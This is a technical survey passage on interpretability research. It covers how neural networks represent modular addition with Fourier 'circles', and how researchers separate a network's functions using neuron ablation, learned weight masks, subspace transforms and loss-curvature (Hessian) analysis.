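Keeping one circle and deleting the rest tests instead whether that circle is sufficient. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) did this in networks trained to add modulo 59. One circle could not do the task, two still left a considerable loss, and three brought it close to zero. The trained network therefore needed several circles, even though any one of them is algebraically enough. A single circle has a margin of only 0.0057 when $p=59$, so small errors elsewhere in the network can outweigh it. A larger circle might overcome those errors, but the remaining circle stays at its original size when the others are deleted.

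Ding and colleagues also tried to make networks learn fewer circles. When they started a network with only the strongest frequency from the end of an earlier run, it regained some of the others and finished with four circles. When they started it with the two strongest, it reached a loss of about $10^{-7}$ using only those two. When they started it with two random frequencies, it finished with at least three. No network in their experiments finished with a single circle.

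### Why several circles survive, and which ones

In Ding and colleagues' networks, the random starting embeddings contain all 29 possible frequencies, but usually only three to five survive training. Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources, in this case the embedding's dimensions. More frequencies survived when the embedding was larger. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, drives the competition. Without it, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. As weight decay increased, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell.

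Which frequencies survived depended largely on the starting weights. Across ten starting embeddings, each used in 50 runs, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. Frequencies whose strength grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps also did better. A simple classifier using both measurements predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. Editing a frequency's strength before training could also change the outcome, and a frequency made much stronger than the rest survived almost every time.

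The circles also affected one another. Ding and colleagues modelled their strengths, listed in a vector $\mathbf{x}$, with the equation

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b},$$

where each entry of the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ gives the effect of one circle's strength on another's growth. It fitted the first 1,000 training steps well, with some pairs of circles helping each other and others competing. But they fitted the matrix to each run afterwards, so it describes the interactions without explaining them.

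He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer an explanation at the level of single neurons. They studied a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and no learned embedding, trained on all sums modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weights followed a cosine wave of a single frequency with some offset, or phase, $\phi$, and its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency with phase $2\phi$. In their mathematical analysis, they replaced the ReLU with squaring. The trained network still got every sum right when they made the same replacement in it, which supports this simplification.

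A neuron with frequency $w$ receives $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi)$. Squaring that sum and multiplying by the output weight $\cos(wc+2\phi)$ gives a contribution to the score of answer $c$ proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\phi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\phi)\Big].$$

The first term in the square brackets is the score from the circle algorithm. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase $\phi$. If the neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, these errors cancel when the network adds the neurons' contributions. He et al. call this majority voting, and the phases in their trained network were spread almost evenly.

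The factor in front doesn't depend on $\phi$, so it doesn't cancel, and it weakens a frequency's contribution for some pairs of inputs. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the factor is 0.05 for frequency 1, 0.81 for frequency 2 and 0.39 for frequency 3, so frequency 1 contributes almost nothing to that sum. Other sums depend mostly on other frequencies. A network of this kind therefore needs several circles to cover all its inputs, as well as to cancel near-misses.

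Adding the three frequencies with these factors gives 1.25 for the right answer, 0.375 for 5 and 6, and −0.5 for the rest. The wrong answers 5 and 6 score higher than the others because they are $2b$ and $2a$ modulo 7. He et al. prove that such false peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$ for any odd prime, even when the frequencies and phases are perfectly balanced. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights increase its margin.

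They also compared different sets of frequencies in hand-built networks with 128 neurons and weights of a fixed size. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and $7.4\times10^{-15}$ with all 11. Dividing the same neurons and total weight size among several frequencies thus gives a much lower loss than using them all for one.

This leaves the question of how each neuron gets its frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, each with an input size $\alpha$, an output size $\beta$ and a misalignment $D = 2\phi-\psi$, where $\psi$ is the output phase. While the weights are small, each frequency develops separately from the others, approximately as follows:

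$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D.$$

The larger a frequency already is, and the better its phases are aligned, the faster it grows. Take the simple case where $D=0$ and $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\beta$. The second equation becomes $d\beta/dt = 2p\beta^2$, which gives

$$\beta(t) = \frac{\beta_0}{1-2p\beta_0 t}.$$

If one frequency starts 10% larger than another, under this formula it reaches infinity by the time the other has grown elevenfold. The approximation breaks down long before that, but it shows how a small head start can decide which frequency a neuron ends up with. He et al. call this a lottery. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability. The proof assumes a squared activation and small starting weights. In their experiments, ReLU neurons also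 ended up with mainly one frequency, plus small amounts of its multiples.

In He and colleagues' network, the frequencies compete within each neuron, and all 11 survive because different neurons have different winners. Most frequencies disappear in Ding and colleagues' networks, and the architecture may account for the difference. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use all the frequencies, and that adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer leaves only a handful, though they do not know why.

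They do show that a handful is enough. Suppose a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, all equally strong. The right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $p=113$, a network needs four frequencies to have an even chance of a margin above $0.1m$, which is close to the number Nanda and colleagues observed. For a prime ten times as large, it would need only about two more. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. A few of their networks used a single frequency, but only at the extremes of the training settings they tried.

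### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers agree that the circuits divide by frequency, but they have disagreed about how each circuit gets from two points on a circle to their sum. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that networks use two different algorithms. A clock adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. A pizza takes the midpoint between the two points:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

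Here $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$ on the circle of frequency $k$. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre determined by the sum $a+b$, and the difference $a-b$ determines its distance from the centre. If the two points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre and the sum is hard to read. The squared factor in He and colleagues' formula arises for the same reason, since their network also adds the two inputs before applying a nonlinear step.

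Attention is the step by which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. The argument was that transformers with fixed, uniform attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with trainable attention learned the clock algorithm, though one network could contain both. If so, a researcher who had worked out one network could not assume that another trained on the same data used the same algorithm.

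McCracken and colleagues reply that both are versions of a more general algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder leaves a set of possible numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but the circles can narrow the possibilities in a similar way. In the table for 3 + 6, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets.

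They found that in every architecture they tried, most neurons in the first hidden layer added a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. Such a neuron is active on a set of neighbouring points on its circle. This claim is about the general algorithm, so clocks and pizzas can still differ in the details of how they carry it out.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that the clock does not arise naturally in the first hidden layer. They trained 703 networks of each of four types, two with attention and two without. They prove that if a neuron's waves in $a$ and $b$ have the same phase, the combined inputs to the neurons of one frequency form a flat disc, as expected for the pizza. If the phases are independent, these inputs form a torus, a two-dimensional surface like that of a ring, which here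 needs four dimensions. Networks with either kind of attention mostly had discs. A clock network downloaded from the original study also had a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Only networks that received the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

They also compared where in the table of inputs each neuron was most active. On their measure of the difference between two distributions, the two kinds of attention were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was at least 0.17 from the networks that formed a torus. But the two kinds of attention were still 0.775 apart on one of the original study's measures, which tests whether the answer responds in the same way to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. Some neurons in the networks with trainable attention also contained the products that a clock needs. Nanda and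 colleagues had likewise found that two of four attention heads multiplied waves of a single frequency.

There is therefore strong evidence that the two kinds of network start with similar geometry, but it doesn't show that their computations are identical throughout. The dispute matters little for separating the circuits, because in both accounts each frequency has its own group of neurons.

### What carries over to unequal rules

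Modular addition suggests why a network might keep a second rule even when the first is always right, although the compression theory in the previous section gives a second perfect rule no value. A circle that always ranks the right answer first still has some loss because the right answer's lead is small. Another circle with different near-misses can increase that lead using little extra capacity. The digit and pattern rules could help each other in the same way. A 7 that looks like a 1 will rarely appear with a pattern that resembles one of the patterns for 1, so a network that adds up both kinds of evidence can be more confident than one that uses either rule alone.

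However, the symmetry between circles removes most of what makes unequal rules hard to study. No circle is simpler than another, so simplicity bias can't separate them, and the starting weights largely decide which ones survive. With digits and patterns, difficulty would matter too, and a method that predicted survival from the starting weights alone might fail. Pure and conflict sets are also impossible here. Every circle uses the same $a$ and $b$ and supports the same answer, so an experimenter cannot present one circle's cue without the others or make two cues disagree. A double dissociation would have to compare how much each frequency contributes to the scores, because task accuracy doesn't distinguish the circles.

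The experimenter also knows in advance to look for waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that some other modular operations have no known formula to compare a network with. Theories of how the circles arise also usually start by describing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes part of what the theories should explain, and tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data instead. A method for finding unknown rules would have to work without being given such a description in advance.

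Modular addition does temporarily include one pair of unequal rules, memorisation and the circles. A network memorises its training sums before it groks, and the circles develop while that memory remains. The circles work on all sums, whereas memorised answers help only on the training sums, so the unseen sums act as a pure set for the circles. To isolate memorisation, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training sums. This loss fell during the first 1,400 passes through the data, as the network memorised them, then rose until about pass 9,400. The loss with the frequencies left in stayed flat during that rise, which suggests that the network was gradually relying more on the circles and less on memory. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only after that, when weight decay removed most of what remained of the memorised solution.

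Results from He and colleagues suggest that the two rules are less separate than this. By the end of memorisation, each neuron in their network had already begun to show its final frequency, mixed with smaller amounts of others that weight decay later removed. Memorisation and the general rule therefore used the same neurons, so deleting whole neurons would have damaged both.

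## Separating parts by neurons, weight masks and subspaces of activations

The simplest way to separate two rules is to sort the neurons into groups and delete one group at a time. This fails when the rules share neurons, as memorisation and the circles did in He and colleagues' networks. In that case, an experimenter can look for separate parts among individual weights or among directions in a layer's activation space.

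### Deleting whole neurons

On another task, memorisation and the general rule use largely different neurons. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks on sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and learns from 1,000 examples. It groks, much as the modular-addition networks do, and its accuracy on new examples jumps from chance to 100%.

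Merrill and colleagues ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights, then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that could give all the network's answers without the rest. This group shrank by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise, ending at six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Three numbers have eight possible combinations of signs, so eight neurons could each detect one combination. They also constructed a solution with six neurons. A solution with four exists too, but none of their networks found it. The group sizes alone are only weak evidence of what the neurons compute.

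They then traced the final group back through training and compared it with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average weights until shortly before the jump, when the final group's weights grew quickly. From then on, this group reproduced the whole network's answers on the test set, while the other neurons became worse at doing so. One rule had largely replaced the other, so the finished network is unlikely to show a double dissociation.

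Merrill and colleagues also found that the early rule is more than memorisation. Before their small transformer grokked modular addition, its accuracy on unseen sums matched the share of those sums it could get right by swapping the two numbers and recalling a memorised answer. Unseen sums are therefore not quite a pure set for the circles unless the experimenter also keeps the swapped version of each one out of training.

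Ranking neurons by the size of their weights shows which ones matter to the network as a whole, but not which rule each neuron contributes to when two rules are active.

### Learning which weights a function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that neurons are the wrong unit for separating functions. Two functions can pass through the same neuron using different weights, and the neuron then does little more than carry signals. Their method learns a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept (1) or deleted (0).

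1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target function, such as addition in a network that both adds and multiplies, and keep only the training examples that need it.
3. Give each weight $w_i$ a score $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. The probability starts at 0.9.
4. For each batch of examples, draw a random mask $b$ from these probabilities and run the network with weights $b_i w_i$. Adjust the scores to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$. The second term pushes every score down, so a weight tends to survive only if the target function needs it.
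5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

The fourth step has a technical difficulty, because $b_i$ jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no useful gradient. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw a smooth number first,

$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. They set $b_i$ to 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The network runs with $b_i$, but the gradient calculation treats it as $s_i$. A mask with values between 0 and 1 would be easier to train, but it could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

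If $\alpha$ is too low, the mask keeps weights that the function doesn't need, and two functions will seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the mask loses weights that the function needs. Csordás and colleagues set $\alpha$ by training a mask on the full task, raising $\alpha$ until accuracy begins to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

Inverting the finished mask deletes exactly the weights it kept, which ablates the target function. They tried this on two tasks. In the first, a network with five layers of 2,000 neurons adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specifies which one to perform. In the second, the network does two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. Guessing would score about 1%.

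| Functions | Weights deleted | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Addition, multiplication | Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| $a+b$, $c+d$ | Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| $a+b$, $c+d$ | Those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| $a+b$, $c+d$ (hidden layers only) | Those for $a+b$ | 7% | 62% |
| $a+b$, $c+d$ (hidden layers only) | Those for $c+d$ | 63% | 8% |

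Addition and multiplication do not dissociate, because deleting the multiplication weights ruins both. The masks overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in the hidden ones. Multiplication also needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which complicates any measure of the overlap. Csordás and colleagues use two such measures, where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of weights that the two masks keep:

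$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{IoMin}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}.$$

If multiplication used all the addition weights, IoMin would be 1 but IoU would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26. IoU can therefore be low even when one function uses all of the other's weights.

The two additions dissociate. They still do so, though less cleanly, in the last two rows of the table, where the first and last layers kept everything that the full task needs. The dissociation is therefore not just a result of cutting a pair's own input connections, which would disable its addition whatever the hidden layers did.

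Two identical operations used separate weights, while two different operations shared many, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether functions have the same inputs and outputs than on how similar they are. To check that the method can detect sharing, they copied weights in the first and last layers so that the two pairs were indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. The digit and pattern rules have all their inputs and outputs in common, so their masks would probably overlap too, especially at the two ends of the network.

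When Csordás and colleagues left the first and last layers unmasked and deleted one addition's weights from the hidden layers, the network still got about 90% on both additions. It apparently had redundant routes to the same answer, which the mask had left out. The penalty on the scores would favour leaving them out, since a second route adds weights without adding much accuracy. A mask therefore identifies one sufficient set of weights, and deleting that set need not remove the function. Training several masks from different random starts can reveal other routes. On pairs of classes in an image classifier, repeated masks had an average IoU of 93%, so hidden alternatives were probably rare there.

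### Masks that create a function

A mask can also make a network do something it did not do before. Suppose a neuron receives the digit evidence $a$ through two connections, with weights 1 and −1, and the pattern evidence $b$ through one connection with weight 1. Its total is $a-a+b=b$, so it ignores the digit. A mask trained on digits can remove the connection with weight −1, which changes the total to $a+b$ and makes the neuron respond to the digit.

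This effect is strong in large networks. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, trained masks on networks with random, untrained weights. With the best masks and the original random weights, the networks scored 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones raised the MNIST score to 97.8%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training of the same network. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) also reports masks on random weights that match the performance of a fully trained network. Good performance under a mask therefore doesn't prove that the network contained the function before the mask was trained.

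To test whether a mask makes layers compute something new, Csordás and colleagues masked only about half of a network's layers. If it did, the unmasked layers, which kept all their original weights, should not have been able to use the result. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except when they masked the early layers of the largest network on the two-addition task. Accuracy fell only slightly in a smaller version of that network, and they suspect that the large one combined several routes to each answer and that the mask cut some of them partway through.

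A more direct control is to run the whole procedure on untrained networks and see how much structure appears. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down* with an odd-one-out task. Each example has four images, each showing two shapes. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. They trained one mask to pick out images that break the "inside" condition and another to pick out images that break the "touching" condition, then inverted each mask. They also used other pairs of image rules, and rules about grammatical agreement in sentences.

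Deleting the weights for one rule generally harmed performance on that rule more than on the other. But three sets of results did not differ significantly from those of randomly initialised networks, so in those cases the masks are not evidence of anything the networks had learned. The results for the other rules did differ. In networks that had to check both the number of shapes and whether they touched, "touching" appeared to have a small subnetwork of its own, while "number" was more spread out.

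The inverted mask is not trained to perform the other function, so if the ablated network still performs that function, the mask is unlikely to have created it. If the target function fails, the result is harder to interpret, since deleting many weights can disrupt a function for unrelated reasons. Deleting an equal number of random weights would help to show whether the failure depends on which weights are deleted.

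Researchers still use learned masks. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) trains masks over both the weights and the connections between components, with the same kind of random sampling. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), masks over a model's components gave much smaller circuits than ranking the components by gradient did. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes earlier masking studies as giving mixed evidence on whether networks are modular. All these masks also require the experimenter to choose in advance which function to look for.

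### Rotating and stretching the activations

Neither neurons nor individual weights can separate two quantities that a rotation has mixed together. Saha and colleagues therefore look for a better set of axes. They take the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of a layer with $D$ neurons, multiply them by a $D\times D$ matrix $Q$, and cut the result into three blocks:

$$Q\mathbf{h}=[\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}].$$

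The first block should carry function A and the second function B. The third is a remainder, which is necessary because a layer usually contains more than two functions. What distinguishes the levels of modularity is how freely $Q$ can mix the neurons:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activation space and keeps all lengths and angles.
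- An invertible matrix can also stretch the space and change its angles, within a limit on its condition number, which is the ratio of its greatest stretch to its least.

Each family contains the one before it. If only the last succeeds, the two functions occupy separate directions that are not at right angles.

The two-neuron example can show why that matters. Suppose $a$ lies along the direction (1, 0) and $b$ along (0.6, 0.8), so that

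$$n_1=a+0.6b,\qquad n_2=0.8b.$$

The next layer can recover $b$ as $1.25\,n_2$ and $a$ as $n_1-0.75\,n_2$. With $a=4$ and $b=2$, the activations are 5.2 and 1.6. Setting neuron 1 to zero destroys $a$ and leaves $b$ at 2, but setting neuron 2 to zero changes $a$ from 4 to 5.2. No rotation can fix this, because the two directions that need removing are not at right angles. With an invertible map, $n_1-0.75\,n_2$ and $1.25\,n_2$ can be the new axes, and setting either to zero leaves the other unchanged.

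To find $Q$, Saha and colleagues record activations on both tasks and train $Q$ together with two linear readouts, one that does task A using only $\mathbf{z}_A$ and one that does task B using only $\mathbf{z}_B$. They then run the original network on fresh trials. At every time step they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, and apply $Q^{-1}$ to return to the ordinary activations. The training loss encourages each block to be sufficient for its own task but does not penalise information about the other task. However, they choose among saved versions of $Q$ by how selective the drops in accuracy are, so the test needs fresh trials.

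Their double dissociation index summarises the outcome. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the falls in accuracy on tasks A and B when they ablate that task's own block, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the collateral falls when they ablate the other block. The index is the difference

$$\text{DDI}=\min(f_A,f_B)-\max(c_A,c_B),$$

or zero if that difference is negative. The index compares the weaker of the two intended effects with the worse of the two side effects. In the first invented table of digit and pattern accuracies, the intended falls were 0.83 and 0.84 and the side effects 0.02 and 0.01, so the index is 0.81. If ablating part A had also reduced pattern accuracy to 40%, the index would be 0.28. A positive value therefore doesn't rule out substantial sharing. Applied to the average accuracies from the weight masks, the index is 0.03 for addition and multiplication, 0.71 for the two additions, and 0.54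 for the two additions in the hidden layers only.

### Networks trained on eleven tasks

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 cognitive tasks at once, such as comparing stimuli or remembering them over a delay. Two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, share no computation. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed ReLU, and others used tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

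For the simplest split, they scored each neuron by how much more its activation varies during one task than during the other:

$$\text{FTV}_i=\frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i)-\text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i)+\text{Var}_B(h_i)}.$$

A neuron that varies only during task A scores 1, and one that varies only during task B scores −1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Splitting by these scores, by a rotation and by an invertible map gave the following values of the index:

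| Split | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by score | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Rotations and linear maps found parts of the tanh networks that could be ablated separately, though not perfectly. An experimenter who tested only neurons would conclude that these networks were not modular, because even a learned permutation, which looks for the best assignment of neurons to tasks, reached only 0.08. In the softplus column, linear maps scored 0.70 and rotations 0.73. Every rotation is an invertible linear map, so the best linear map can't do worse than the best rotation. The search therefore does not always find the best map, and a low score may reflect a poor search rather than a network that is not modular.

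To check whether a flexible enough map could find a separation where none exists, Saha and colleagues tried pairs of tasks that do share computation, such as the comparison task and a version of it with a delay. The best linear map for any of these pairs scored only about 0.05.

A stricter test used networks that receive moving, coloured stimuli and must output either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero, but linear maps averaged 0.26. The highest score possible for an ablation that reduced a task to guessing was 0.37, because the networks were only 87% accurate before ablation and guessing gives 50%. The flexibility of linear maps does not produce this result alone, since random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01.

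The same networks show why ablation is necessary. The single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion did so well, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 (1 would be perfect). Yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The multidimensional blocks had a much larger effect:

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
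| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The last row shows that the remainder holds something that both tasks use, so the two computations are not entirely separate.

Saha and colleagues report a similar ordering in large pretrained models. Linear maps generally separated the content of an image from its artistic style better than rotations did, and rotations did so better than permutations. In these models, they measured whether images that were close together in a block had the same content or style, but they did not ablate the blocks. Their evidence is therefore about how the information is arranged, and the motion result is a reason not to assume that the models depend on it in the same way.

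### Five hidden processes in one stream

Saha and colleagues had to train $Q$ to find the parts, but in the hidden-factor design, theory predicts them in advance. *Transformers learn factored representations* describes an experiment with five processes. At each step, three of them emit one of three symbols, and the other two emit one of four. Each combination of symbols has its own arbitrary token, so there are $3^3\times4^2=432$ tokens, or 433 with the start-of-sequence marker. The transformer receives only these tokens, with no information that token 347, for example, represents five symbols.

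Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, and two numbers describe what the past reveals about it. A factored code for all five processes therefore needs $5\times2=10$ dimensions, while a joint code, which tracks every combination of states, needs $3^5-1=242$.

The experimenters first showed that a linear readout could recover the state of every process from the activations. This would be true of a joint code as well as a factored one, because adding up the right entries in a joint table of probabilities gives the probabilities for any one process. To distinguish the two codes, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. A joint code would need 135. The trained network needed about 11, down from roughly 100 before training. That network was only 120 neurons wide, too narrow to hold the full joint code, but networks 480 neurons wide also used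 a factored code.

They used a "vary-one" procedure to find the subspace of activations for each process. They held the symbols of four processes fixed, let the fifth vary, and recorded the activations. Subtracting the average removed whatever the four fixed processes contributed. They repeated this with many settings of the fixed processes, pooled the results, and took the directions in which the activations varied most as the subspace for the fifth process. Then they did the same for each of the others.

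If the five subspaces were fully separate, their dimensions would add up to the dimension of all of them together. The sum was 14 and the total was 12, so they overlapped slightly. But this count can't show that the subspaces are at right angles. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) also add up to two dimensions. A second measure tests the angles:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|Q_A^{\top}Q_B\big\|_F^2.$$

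The columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, $d$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. For the two directions above, it is $0.6^2=0.36$. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only among the first two directions of each subspace, which is the number of directions the theory predicts for each process.

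The procedure requires varying one process while freezing the rest, which is impossible when processes influence one another. The experimenters also trained a network on a chain of five processes, each dependent on the outputs of those before it. For this network they had to rely on the linear readouts and the dimension count. The network again used about ten dimensions.

### A preference for factoring

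A factored code loses no information when the processes are independent given the tokens. To test a case where it does, the experimenters replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens with random ones. An unlikely token might then be noise, which would carry no information about any of the five processes. The best estimates for the processes therefore become correlated, and a factored code can't store the correlation.

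At every noise level up to 50%, the networks first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed near that number, and with more they slowly expanded and predicted better. *Transformers learn factored representations* interprets this as a built-in preference for factoring, even when it makes predictions less accurate. But the early stage could also occur because networks learn the strongest patterns first, since the individual processes may be stronger patterns than the correlations between them. Without noise, the networks had ample room for a joint code and did not use one, but this does not settle the question, because a joint code offered no advantage in that case.

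The preference also varies with architecture. A plain recurrent network 32 neurons wide used about 10 dimensions, and one 64 neurons wide used about 16. Both are far fewer than a joint code would need, though they match the theory less closely than the transformer results did.

### From subspaces back to weights

A subspace shows where a layer holds the result of a computation, but the weights that produced it may be in earlier layers. For example, the last hidden layer of an image classifier could hold the digit evidence and the pattern evidence in orthogonal subspaces even if both came from the same filters in every earlier layer.

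There is a partial translation from activations to weights. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$, then removing block A beforehand is the same as replacing $W$ with

$$W'=W\,Q^{-1}D\,Q,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with zeros for block A and ones elsewhere. This edit stops the next layer from reading the digit evidence, but the earlier weights go on computing it. In the five-process experiment, the factoring did extend to one set of weights. The table that assigns a vector to each token had about 12 significant directions, which is the number needed to encode the five symbols separately. The weights in the later layers could still be shared among the processes.

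Weight masks can't fill this gap, because they can only keep or delete one weight at a time. In the rotated pair, where $n_1=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $n_2=(a-b)/\sqrt2$, suppose a neuron in the next layer reads them with weights 3 and 1. Its total is

$$3n_1+n_2=\frac{4a+2b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Deleting the first weight leaves $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, and deleting the second leaves $(3a+3b)/\sqrt2$, so both cues remain either way. Changing the weights from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1 leaves $2b/\sqrt2$, which removes the digit evidence and keeps the pattern evidence unchanged. This edit lowers both weights by 2, so it moves them along a single direction in weight space.

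## Separating parts by the curvature of the loss

Lowering both weights on the rotated pair removed the digit evidence, but only someone who already knew the rotation would have thought to try it. The loss can point to the same direction without that knowledge. If a neuron in the next layer reads $n_1$ and $n_2$ with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, its total is

$$\frac{(w_1+w_2)\,a+(w_1-w_2)\,b}{\sqrt2}.$$

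With pure digits there is no pattern evidence $b$, so the total depends only on $w_1+w_2$. Raising both weights together changes the loss on digits, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not. With pure patterns, only the second kind of change affects the loss. An experimenter can therefore find both directions by measuring how each loss responds to small weight changes. Vaintrob and Rimsky applied this idea to all of a network's weights at once.

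### The Hessian near a trained solution

Let $\theta$ be the list of all the weights and $\Delta$ a small change to them. The new loss is approximately

$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2L/\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the last term determines how much the loss rises.

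An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction $v$ for which $Hv=\lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $v$ has length 1, moving the weights a distance $t$ along it raises the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 20 and by only 0.0001 when $\lambda$ is 0.02. The top eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues, are therefore the combinations of weights that most affect the loss. The same network has a different Hessian for every dataset, so if the experimenter measures the loss on pure digits alone, the top eigenvectors are the combinations on which the digit rule most depends.

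Few directions are very sharp. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Ganguli, 2019) reports that several studies had observed one direction of high curvature per class in classifiers. The digit-and-pattern network would therefore have ten. Vaintrob and Rimsky estimate that each of its two rules depends on about 100 directions, so the sharpest ten probably make up only part of either rule.

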